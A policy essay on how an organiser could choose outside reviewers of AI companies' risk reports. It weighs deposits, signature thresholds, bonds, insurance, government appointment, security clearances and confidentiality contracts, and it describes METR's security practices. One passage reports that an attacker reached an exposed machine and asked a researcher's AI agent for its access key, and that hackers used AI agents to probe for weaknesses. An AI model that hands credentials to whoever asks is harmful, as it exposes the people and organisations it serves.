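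Losing a deposit is a poor sign that a candidate is frivolous. In the 2017 general election, 1,568 candidates, or 47.5 percent, lost theirs. The Green Party lost 456 deposits, almost 98 percent of those it had paid, which cost it £228,000. The Greens were a national party with a serious programme, and they evidently treated the deposit as the price of appearing on the ballot. The share of candidates who lost their deposits fell by 16.3 percentage points after the 1985 change, but this is weak evidence of deterrence because the change also made deposits much easier to keep.

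The deposit hasn't kept out everyone it was meant to deter. The UK government's *Nominations* (2026) reports problems with sham and disruptive candidates, and says that at the 2024 election several people stood under the same name in different constituencies. Its remedy is to make candidates prove their identity and sign a declaration that they understand it is a crime to knowingly give false information. An organiser could copy both measures for almost nothing.

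Britain's Electoral Commission recommended abolishing election deposits in 2015. Parallel Parliament's *Scrap all election deposits to open up democracy* quotes the Commission as saying it did not think the ability to pay was "a relevant or appropriate criterion". NALC's *Standing up for common sense* reports that the Commission wanted to keep the requirement for supporters' signatures. The amounts were also hard to explain. Local Government Lawyer's *Watchdog launches consultation on system for standing for election* reports that the deposit for police and crime commissioner candidates was £5,000, ten times the deposit for parliamentary candidates.

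A Canadian judge, Inglis (2017), reached a similar conclusion in *Szuchewycz v Canada (Attorney General)*, striking down a $1,000 candidate deposit that had been fully refundable by 2015. Kieran Szuchewycz, whose family of three lived on about $2,000 a month, challenged the deposit after officials refused his nomination. Inglis reasoned that a serious candidate might be unable to spare the money, while a frivolous one seeking publicity might gladly pay. The government had shown that more people ran after it changed the deposit rules, but not how many of them were frivolous. In her view, the deposit filtered out only people who couldn't part with $1,000 for the length of the election. In the formula, a deposit that candidates almost always get back tests *k* and hardly tests *q*.

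Inglis upheld the rule that candidates in most districts must collect 100 signatures. Gathering them takes effort, but Szuchewycz had comfortably passed 100 after two days in a district where he didn't live.

### How protesters beat the signature rule

Canada's signature rule did not stop the Longest Ballot Committee from filling ballots with candidates to protest politicians writing their own election rules. In a June 2024 statement included in CPC(M-L)'s *Longest Ballot Committee Breaks Record For Most Candidates on a Single Ballot*, the committee said volunteers had collected 12,543 signatures for a Toronto by-election with 84 candidates. An August 2025 by-election in Alberta had more than 210 candidates, according to The Hill Times' *MPs have left Elections Canada high and dry*.

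The protesters could do this because one voter may sign for any number of candidates. According to the news outlet CKOM, Canada's chief electoral officer, Stéphane Perrault, found that the same people tended to sign all the papers. Once a volunteer has persuaded someone to sign for one candidate, getting that person to sign for fifty more takes almost no extra effort. The number of signatures on each form therefore no longer reflects much effort, even though it still looks like evidence of support.

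A deposit might have stopped the protesters. At $1,000 each, 200 candidates would have had to raise $200,000. Tying that up for two months at 5 percent a year would cost less than $2,000, so the obstacle would have been finding the cash. Inglis doesn't consider this point in favour of deposits in the judgment, though the deposit would have worked by exhausting the protesters' money and not by showing who was sincere.

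*Becoming a Candidate in an Election*, a March 2026 report by Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs, recommended letting each voter sign for only one candidate. The committee also heard a proposal to require 1,000 signatures. Perrault opposed a higher requirement because he wanted candidacy to stay accessible, and another witness warned that a higher requirement would hurt independents more than party candidates. Perrault also said that officials don't have time under current deadlines to compare all the signatures systematically.

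An organiser choosing AI reviewers would need the same one-signature rule. Otherwise, a campaign could set up ten institutes and submit the same 200,000 names for each. Comparing the lists would be easier than in a national election, since there would be few applicants and no polling day. The organiser would still have to check that the signatories were real people, which is harder when they sign online. The committee also recommended that rival candidates in a district stop sharing an official agent, the person who handles a campaign's money. Similarly, an organiser could count applicants with the same directors or main funder as one group.

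### What signature thresholds keep out

The best evidence on the effect of a very high signature threshold comes from Ohio. In 1951, after a third-party candidate nearly changed the result of the state's presidential vote, Ohio began requiring new parties to collect signatures equal to 15 percent of the last vote for governor. The US Supreme Court struck down the law in 1968. By 1972, minor candidates for Congress needed only 1 percent in their district.

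*The impact of ballot access restrictions on electoral competition* (Drometer and Rincke, 2008) used the ruling as a natural experiment, comparing House of Representatives elections in Ohio with those in Illinois, a similar state that kept its 5 percent rule throughout. The data covered 799 races between 1952 and 1984. Before the ruling, both states averaged about 0.01 minor-party and independent candidates per race. Afterwards, Ohio averaged 0.44 and Illinois 0.08. In the main estimates, the ruling added 0.25 to 0.31 candidates per race, or about one more in every three or four races. Estimates using other comparison states or a shorter period were somewhat smaller, at 0.18 to 0.23.

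The result is fairly convincing because the court forced the change on Ohio. In most states, politicians set the threshold and may raise it when they fear a strong challenger, so comparing strict states with lenient ones can mislead. Similarly, an AI company that ran its own selection of reviewers could require more signatures after a critic got in, and present the change as a test of seriousness.

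Two other studies compare states with different rules. *Ballot Access Restrictions and Candidate Entry in Elections* (Stratmann 2005) covers elections to state lower houses in 1998 and 2000. Higher filing fees reduced the number of candidates from both major and minor parties, but had a larger effect on minor parties. Stricter signature requirements reduced the number of major-party candidates. *Ballot Access Requirements, Public Funding of Candidates, and Candidate Entry* (Dowling 2008) covers elections for governor from 1980 to 2005 and found that fees and signature requirements both reduced the number of candidates. Fees ranged from $75 in Hawaii to $4,000 in Texas, and signature requirements ranged from 25 in Tennessee to 10,000 in Virginia.

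In Dowling's model, which closely resembles the deposit formula, a person runs for office if its value multiplied by the chance of winning exceeds the cost of running. His results suggest that even experienced politicians respond to costs that are small compared with the cost of a campaign for governor. But public funding for campaigns did not appear to bring in more candidates, so an organiser shouldn't assume that grants to poorer reviewers would make up for the reviewers a high deposit deterred.

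All three studies count candidates, but none measures whether the people who stayed away were less serious than those who ran. The studies are good evidence that fees and signatures reduce the number of applicants, but not that either selects the right ones. Ohio's old law, for example, shut out parties with real support.

Signatures also favour groups that already have members. Suppose a university lab has to pay canvassers $5 a signature. If a place is worth $50,000 to the lab, it will stop at 10,000 signatures, and it never gets the money back. A union that can email its members for 10 cents a signature could collect 500,000 for the same sum. The union isn't fifty times as serious, but its signatures do show that many people would take notice of what it reported, which the lab's deposit wouldn't show. That may be a good reason to reserve a place for the union, but it has little to do with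 whether the union would do the work well.

An organiser could instead ask each applicant to critique a risk report that is already public, which is closer to the job. In Spence's terms this is a better signal, because a competent group can do it with less effort than an incompetent one. The signal is weaker now that anyone can have an AI model draft a plausible critique in minutes. The organiser would therefore have to question applicants about their work in person, although a capable spy would still pass.

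### Bonds and liability insurance

In other fields, verifiers more often have to carry insurance than put down a deposit. The EU's AI Act requires the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to have liability insurance, unless a government assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. California requires firms that verify companies' greenhouse gas reports to carry at least $4 million of professional liability insurance. It also requires notaries to have a $15,000 surety bond, under which a surety company pays people the notary has wronged and then recovers the money from the notary.

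| | Money needed at the start | When it pays out | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | The full amount | The reviewer breaks a stated rule | The reviewer |
| Surety bond | A yearly fee, and sometimes collateral | Someone makes a valid claim | The reviewer, who repays the surety company |
| Liability insurance | A yearly premium | The reviewer is liable for a loss that the policy covers | Mostly the insurer |

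A bond could partly solve the problem for serious groups with little money. If a surety company charged 2 percent a year, a $500,000 bond would cost $10,000, and the group wouldn't need $500,000 in cash up front. Including a 2 percent chance of having to repay the full amount, the expected cost would be $20,000, compared with $35,000 for an equal deposit. But the surety company would want to know that the group could repay it, so a group with few assets might have to offer collateral or pay a much higher fee.

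Insurance is a weaker signal, because a careless reviewer doesn't bear most of the loss it causes. It can still sort applicants if the insurer investigates them. Suppose an insurer charged a careful group $15,000 for cover and a careless one $100,000. The frivolous group from the earlier example would face the higher price and drop out, because a place is worth only $20,000 to it. If the insurer couldn't tell the two groups apart and charged both $15,000, both would apply. Insurers have almost no record of claims against AI reviewers, so for now they would probably struggle to tell careful groups from careless ones.

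Bonds and insurance would also protect the company much better than the public, because a company whose secrets leaked could identify a loss and claim for it, while members of the public who relied on a lenient review would struggle to prove their loss. Insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so a policy might pay for a stolen laptop but not for espionage.

### Appointment by a government

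With a government appointment, the university lab could become a reviewer without half a million dollars or a large membership. A minister or a government institute could appoint the lab because the lab's staff are good at the work, which neither money nor signatures can show.

But a minister can sign an appointment letter in a minute, perhaps as a favour to a donor or a friendly think tank. Appointment could also be the easiest route for a spy, since a government that wanted an American company's methods for its own AI industry could appoint people to take them. The organiser would therefore have to decide which governments to accept appointments from, and a company would probably object to some of them for reasons of its own.

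The exception in the EU's insurance rule suggests one way to make a government's appointment of a reviewing group more meaningful. The organiser could require the government to accept liability, up to a stated sum, for any leak by the group. A government that might have to pay $10 million would have a reason to check the group's staff and computers before signing. A hostile government might think the secrets were worth the money, so the organiser would still need its own security checks.

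A government could also put up the deposit for a group that can't afford one. The group would then have no money at risk, and the deposit would show only that the government was confident in the group. If the group had to contribute a tenth of the deposit, it would have some money at risk. On a $100,000 deposit, its share would be $10,000, which most universities could afford.

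## What shows that a reviewer can keep the information safe

A reviewer can let a secret slip in conversation or deliberately pass on documents, and an attacker can break into the reviewer's computers. In his proposal for open applications, Greenblatt suggests that security clearances might be enough to show that a group won't leak. But clearances mainly guard against dishonest people, and METR's two known security incidents both involved its computers.

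### Careless, dishonest and hacked reviewers

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, collect examples of how sensitive material has escaped. The paper comes from the defence think tank RUSI, was supported by Google and draws on discussions with 39 experts. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Approving the recipients evidently wasn't enough, because somebody had to upload the file, though Hurel and colleagues call this accidental exposure. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen login tokens from a chatbot connected to companies' Salesforce accounts and used them to copy large amounts of customer data. A reviewer with a login to an AI company's systems could give attackers a similar way in.

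The paper also rates how much each kind of access adds to each risk. For test results and other evaluation data, the closest match to a risk report, the only high rating is for accidental exposure. The ratings are expert opinion, and the paper is about outsiders who test models, not those who read reports. Still, the rating makes sense, because someone who reads a risk report usually has no copy of the model to steal but knows many things that would interest a competitor.

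Each of the usual safeguards leaves gaps:

| Safeguard | Careless remark | Dishonest insider | Break-in at the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance | Brings training and penalties, but only for classified information | Screens for foreign ties, debts and past misconduct | Little; the government approves storage of classified material separately |
| Security certification | May check that staff get training | Can check access limits and logs | Its main purpose, but only for the systems the auditor examined |
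| Confidentiality contract | Gives staff a reason to be careful | Lets the company sue if it can prove who leaked | Can require safeguards and prompt notice |
| Company premises and hardware | No protection once the reviewer goes home | Makes copying harder, but not remembering | Keeps documents off the reviewer's computers |

Which safeguard helps most depends on which danger is largest. Suppose, using invented figures, that in a given year a reviewer has a 3 percent chance of a careless leak, a 0.5 percent chance of having a spy on its staff and a 5 percent chance of a break-in. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 8.3 percent. Halving the chance of a spy through vetting would lower the total only to 8.1 percent, while having the reviewer read everything on the company's machines might cut the chance of a break-in to 0.5 percent and the total to 4 percent. This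 calculation treats all leaks as equally bad, but a spy who knows what to look for could do far more damage than a careless remark, which is the best argument for vetting people who see the most valuable secrets.

### How US clearances work

The rules for private organisations are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code, an employee must have a favourable decision from the government, a need to know the information and a signed nondisclosure agreement before seeing classified information.

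The applicant fills in a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints. Investigators check records and may hold interviews, and some agencies also use a polygraph. One level of investigation covers access up to Secret, and a more demanding one covers Top Secret. Vetting continues after clearance is granted. The employer has to report damaging information about cleared staff and suspicious attempts by outsiders to get secrets from them.

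An employer can request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, or for people who have accepted a written job offer. It has to keep the number of requests to a minimum and may not build "a cache of cleared employees" in case they become useful. A reviewer therefore couldn't clear its whole staff now to be ready for a classified review next year.

The organisation needs its own clearance too. Under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, it can't apply for one. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the organisation must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. It must also:

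- exist under US law and be located in the United States or its territories;
- have a record of integrity and lawful conduct;
- have a cleared senior manager and cleared security officials;
- be free of foreign ownership, control or influence to a degree that would conflict with the national interest.

An organisation under foreign influence can still qualify if the government accepts arrangements that limit that influence. But it has to report material changes, including talks that could lead to a foreign takeover.

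There is no reliable current figure for how long a security clearance takes. The Government Accountability Office found that 63 percent of the clearance statistics from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were inaccurate or incomplete (Bureaucracy Times, *The Clearance Office's Numbers Are Mostly Wrong*, 2026). The figures on waiting times contained an error from 2020 to 2024. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026).

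The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of the background checks, says AI is cutting them from "months to hours". It is using AI to make small decisions and pass them up to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Even if the checks become that fast, someone still has to decide whether to grant the clearance. For organisations seeking clearance, Jones, in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, quotes the agency as "unable to provide a timeline" and reports that in December 2025 it was returning 67 percent of applications as incomplete.

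### Why clearances suit AI reviewers badly

Most of what a reviewer would read isn't classified. The details of how Anthropic trains its models are the company's trade secrets, and the government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A person with a security clearance signs a nondisclosure agreement with the government to protect classified information. If a cleared reviewer told a friend at Google how Anthropic trains Claude, she wouldn't have broken that agreement, though Anthropic could sue her under its own contract with her.

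A group would also find it hard to get a security clearance just to read a company's risk report. It doesn't need access to classified information to do that, so a sponsor would have no proper grounds for putting it forward. If some of the material were classified and the AI company were itself a cleared contractor, the company could act as sponsor. But the company would then decide which reviewers got in, which open application is supposed to prevent.

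People outside government contracting have another route to a clearance. According to *Can You Get a Security Clearance Without a Job Offer?*, a 2010 executive order lets an agency sponsor people from private companies who play a vital part in critical infrastructure, usually for access up to Secret. Someone reviewing a company that runs AI for power grids might qualify, but it is less clear that someone reviewing how fast AI speeds up research would. Either reviewer would still need an agency to sponsor them.

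The citizenship rules would exclude many good reviewers, since AI research relies heavily on people who have moved from other countries. The government can give a foreign citizen limited access, but only if a specific contract urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no suitable American is readily available. This access never extends to Top Secret or intelligence information. The UK AI Security Institute is among the most capable reviewers, but it couldn't get a US facility clearance because it isn't a US organisation. Governments can share secrets with each other in other ways, though. METR is a US nonprofit, but it takes some funding from the UK institute. Officials would probably ask about that funding, even though it isn't the same as control.

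A clearance is also little evidence of whether a reviewer is biased. Investigators look into people's finances partly because debts can make someone easy to bribe, but a reviewer with no debts and $2 million of Anthropic's shares could pass. A clearance doesn't show that an organisation's ordinary computers are secure, either. Even for classified material, the government decides separately whether a cleared organisation can store it safely. An AI company would learn little from that approval about the security of the email and cloud accounts in which a reviewer discusses trade secrets.

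An organiser could still give credit to people who already have clearances for other work. This would favour former officials and defence contractors, who may know little about AI models. The rules also forbid an organisation from using its own clearance "for advertising or promotional purposes". It could presumably tell the organiser about the clearance in private, but using it to persuade the public that the organisation is trustworthy might break the rule.

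### Where a clearance is worth the trouble

The case for clearances is much stronger when a review covers weapons or cyberattacks. Suppose a company says its model gives useless advice on making a nerve agent. To check the claim, a reviewer may need to know which steps are hardest, and the most reliable information on that could be classified. The government can't share it with someone who has no clearance, however discreet they are. For nuclear weapons, US law treats design information as secret even if a private company produced it.

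A clearance investigation is better than a private background check at finding links to foreign intelligence services, because investigators can search government records that employers can't. Hurel and colleagues recommend basing evaluators' level of access on their clearance or the scope of their work, to reduce the risk that someone uses a model's capabilities to cause harm.

Only some reviewers would need clearances. Anthropic's policy already lets different reviewers read different sections of a risk report, so a cleared biologist could read the section on weapons while METR read the one on automated research. An overseer could sponsor clearances for a few specialists early, so that they wouldn't have to wait months after a worrying test result.

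Classified evidence makes a review even harder for the public to check. A reviewer who uses it has to let the government examine the text before publication, so both the company and government officials could remove material. If the government had a large contract with the company, readers might reasonably wonder whether officials had removed material to protect the company rather than national security. Keeping the classified part of the review separate would limit this problem.

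### How METR handles confidential information

METR manages confidential information without relying on security clearances. As of February 2026, it sorted information into six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public to shared only with a small group inside the organisation. Labels on documents and Slack channels show the level, so staff don't have to remember it. METR checks backgrounds and references before hiring, but much of the system exists to prevent honest mistakes.

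Unreleased models get some of the strictest treatment. METR gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. They also say "playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. Only researchers working on the evaluation can generate or see the model's answers, and METR makes them a secret copy of its testing code.

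METR's confidentiality policy lists easy ways to leak information by mistake. A meeting's title can show up on the screen outside a conference room, and staff can give something away by betting on a public forecasting site about a subject they have inside knowledge of. Truthful denials can also reveal information, because if staff always denied having access to a model when they didn't have it, people could guess that a refusal to answer meant yes. METR therefore trains staff with mock questioning and gives them standard answers. It also logs and reviews slips and near-misses.

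These rules are sensible, but they have drawbacks. METR asks staff who comment on AI developers to base their comments on public information, and to leave sweeping judgments to official communications. A researcher who learned something alarming in confidence therefore couldn't hint at it in an interview. Limiting who can see confidential information also limits criticism from colleagues, as METR found with its Frontier Risk Report.

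METR's technical measures protect against break-ins and limit what a dishonest employee could take. Staff need a physical security key or similar device to log in, and most services accept only approved computers. Only programs on an allowlist can run, and METR monitors logs for signs of a stolen account. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year, and outside experts give it ongoing feedback.

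### What METR's security certificate covers

METR also has a SOC 2 report, which many technology companies use to reassure their customers. For this report, an accounting firm examines how an organisation protects its systems, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report assesses whether the safeguards were suitably designed on a particular date, and a Type II report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

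In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)*, the firm Insight Assurance concluded in December 2025 that METR's safeguards were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025, meaning they would give reasonable assurance of meeting its security commitments if they worked as designed. The firm didn't test whether they did.

The report covers the main platform on which METR tests AI models, but not the systems that Amazon runs for METR or the separate spaces where developers try things out. It uses only the security criteria, one of five available sets. Another set covers confidentiality, which would have been relevant because METR handles so many secrets.

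Even a limited report has some value. To get one, METR had to write down its safeguards and have an outside firm agree that the design made sense, which few small nonprofits have done. But an organiser who asked only whether an applicant "has SOC 2" would miss most of what matters, including the report's date, its type, and whether it covered the computers that would hold the company's documents. Organisations also choose and pay the firms that write these reports, so AI companies should read them with some of the caution the public needs when reading paid reviews of AI companies.

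### The attacks on METR in 2026

The certificate was only a few months old when an attacker stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026. A researcher had set up a personal cloud computer to run AI agents and put it on the internet behind a Google login. METR says the app was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written most of the code. A flaw in the app silently turned off the login, leaving the computer open to anyone for several days. The attacker found it, asked one of the agents for its key, and then spent about $600,000 in free credits over three weeks.

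METR was slow to notice the theft because it often runs very large tests and was used to strange error messages. The credits were free, so there was no bill and no spending limit on the key. After discovering the theft, METR cut off the researcher's access, replaced the keys on the machine and told the AI company concerned.

A clearance wouldn't have prevented the theft of the key, because the researcher was honest and made a mistake. The SOC 2 report wouldn't have helped much either, since a personal machine seems to fall outside what the auditor examined. METR's access limits did work, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material and so the stolen key gave access only to models that were already public.

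The second incident came closer to exposing real secrets. In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently to make money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left a database search tool open through a public website, and a bug in the tool could have let an outsider read unpublished test data.

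That database was supposed to contain only data from models that METR didn't consider sensitive, but some outputs from sensitive models had ended up in it by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. METR had briefly taken the tool down during the attack, then put it back online without noticing the bug.

METR believes neither group of attackers reached sensitive data, such as answers from unreleased models or details of how companies train them. To reach it in the second case, the attackers would have had to find the bug, locate the sensitive files and download them without causing any error messages, which METR considers highly unlikely. Its security consultants confirmed its findings on the first attack.

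By the end of July, METR had made several changes:

- It set stricter rules on keeping its keys and data on personal devices, and began reviewing the security of any app that a researcher wants to make public.
- It added spending alerts to keys where it could, and increased its monitoring.
- It moved its public websites to a separate system, so that a mistake there can't expose internal data.
- It hired a security lead and planned to hire a full-time security engineer.

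These are good changes, though some are fairly basic for an organisation that several leading AI companies trust with their secrets. METR also deserves credit for publishing so much about its mistakes. Other reviewers may have had similar incidents that aren't publicly known, so an organiser who counted only known incidents would penalise the most open applicants. It would be better to ask every applicant, in confidence, what incidents it has had in the past two years and what it changed after each one.

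### Reading on the company's machines

A reviewer can avoid many of these problems by keeping no confidential documents. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's equipment and workspace, and the Illinois law will let companies require auditors to read documents on company premises. An attacker who got into METR's own systems would find much less to steal. But the reviewer still remembers what she read, and her draft report eventually has to leave the premises.

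Working this way also gives the company more control. It could see which files a reviewer opened, what she searched for and which employees she messaged. An employee with a safety concern might hesitate to contact a reviewer through an account the employer can read. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off for audits inside AI companies. In-house auditors expose less information to outsiders than an external firm would, but raise more doubts about independence.

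The company and the reviewer could agree on limits to this monitoring. For example, the company's security staff could keep logs of what the reviewer copied but hand over records of her reading and messages only if they suspected a leak. The reviewer could also keep her own phone and meet employees away from the office. Her access should end automatically on the last day of the review, because nobody watches a forgotten account and attackers can get in through it.

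### Confidentiality contracts and reporting danger

A contract can require a reviewer to protect documents, delete them afterwards and tell the company quickly about a break-in. If the reviewer violates the contract, the company can sue, or perhaps keep a deposit. This gives honest reviewers a reason to be careful, but it does less to deter a spy who expects never to get caught.

A confidentiality contract can also be too strict. Suppose a reviewer discovers that a company is hiding test results that show its model could help someone attack a power grid. If the contract bars her from telling anyone, it protects the company at the public's expense.

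Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person isn't liable under federal or state trade secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a lawsuit if they file it under seal. Employers have to mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees, contractors and consultants. An employer that leaves it out can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the person who signed the agreement if that person takes trade secrets.

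The immunity has several gaps for AI reviewers. It covers reports of suspected violations of law, but a company can do something very dangerous without breaking any law. It doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. Because it refers to individuals, it is less certain to protect a nonprofit that reports as an organisation. It covers liability under trade secret law, so there is some doubt about whether it protects a reviewer who is sued for breach of contract. It also doesn't stop a company from ending the reviewer's access.

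New AI laws will make the exception more useful. Illinois requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Once that duty applies, a reviewer who found a company ignoring its framework could report the suspected violation in confidence to the state attorney general. The reviewer in the power grid example could use the exception if the company had also lied in a document required by law. If the company had broken no law, she would need permission in her contract.

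The government's agreement for classified information is broader in one way, because it preserves existing rights to report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general, even if nobody has broken the law. A contract for AI reviewers could use the same test. It could name an official or independent board to receive such reports, and let the reviewer tell the public that she had made one, without revealing the secret. It could also bar the company from ending her access for making a report.

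Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a set number of hours, along with legal protection for research done in good faith. Telling the developer first makes sense when it doesn't know about a problem and can fix it. It doesn't help if the developer already knows and is hiding the problem, so the contract also needs to name someone outside the company whom the reviewer can tell.

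### No shared security standard yet

Each company currently has to decide for itself whether a reviewer is secure enough. In a May 2026 paper, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. They describe security expectations as inconsistent and access decisions as ad hoc.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, includes a section on protecting sensitive information, according to SecureBio, which helped write it. SecureBio applies this by withholding dangerous biological details and protected intellectual property from its public reports, and by saying whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Developers can't remove results merely because they are unfavourable. These are useful rules about what to publish, but SecureBio's account doesn't mention minimum requirements for computer security, staff vetting or reporting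 break-ins.

Other guidance has different aims. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is part of an effort by government institutes to strengthen the science of testing AI. The Frontier Model Forum has described how its members carry out secure third-party assessments, but that description isn't a standard that a new applicant can pass.

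The lack of a standard favours groups that companies already know. METR can point to years of work without a known leak of a company's secrets, while a newcomer has no such record and no agreed test it could pass instead. A company that wanted to keep out a critic could also call the critic's security inadequate without saying what would be adequate.

An organiser could fairly quickly write a basic standard whose requirements depend on what the reviewer keeps. A group that stored confidential documents would need a recent outside test of the systems holding them, strict limits on who could open them, and a duty to report any break-in within, say, 72 hours. A group that read everything on the company's machines would need only trained staff, background checks and a signed contract. A small university lab could meet the second set of requirements without hiring a security team.
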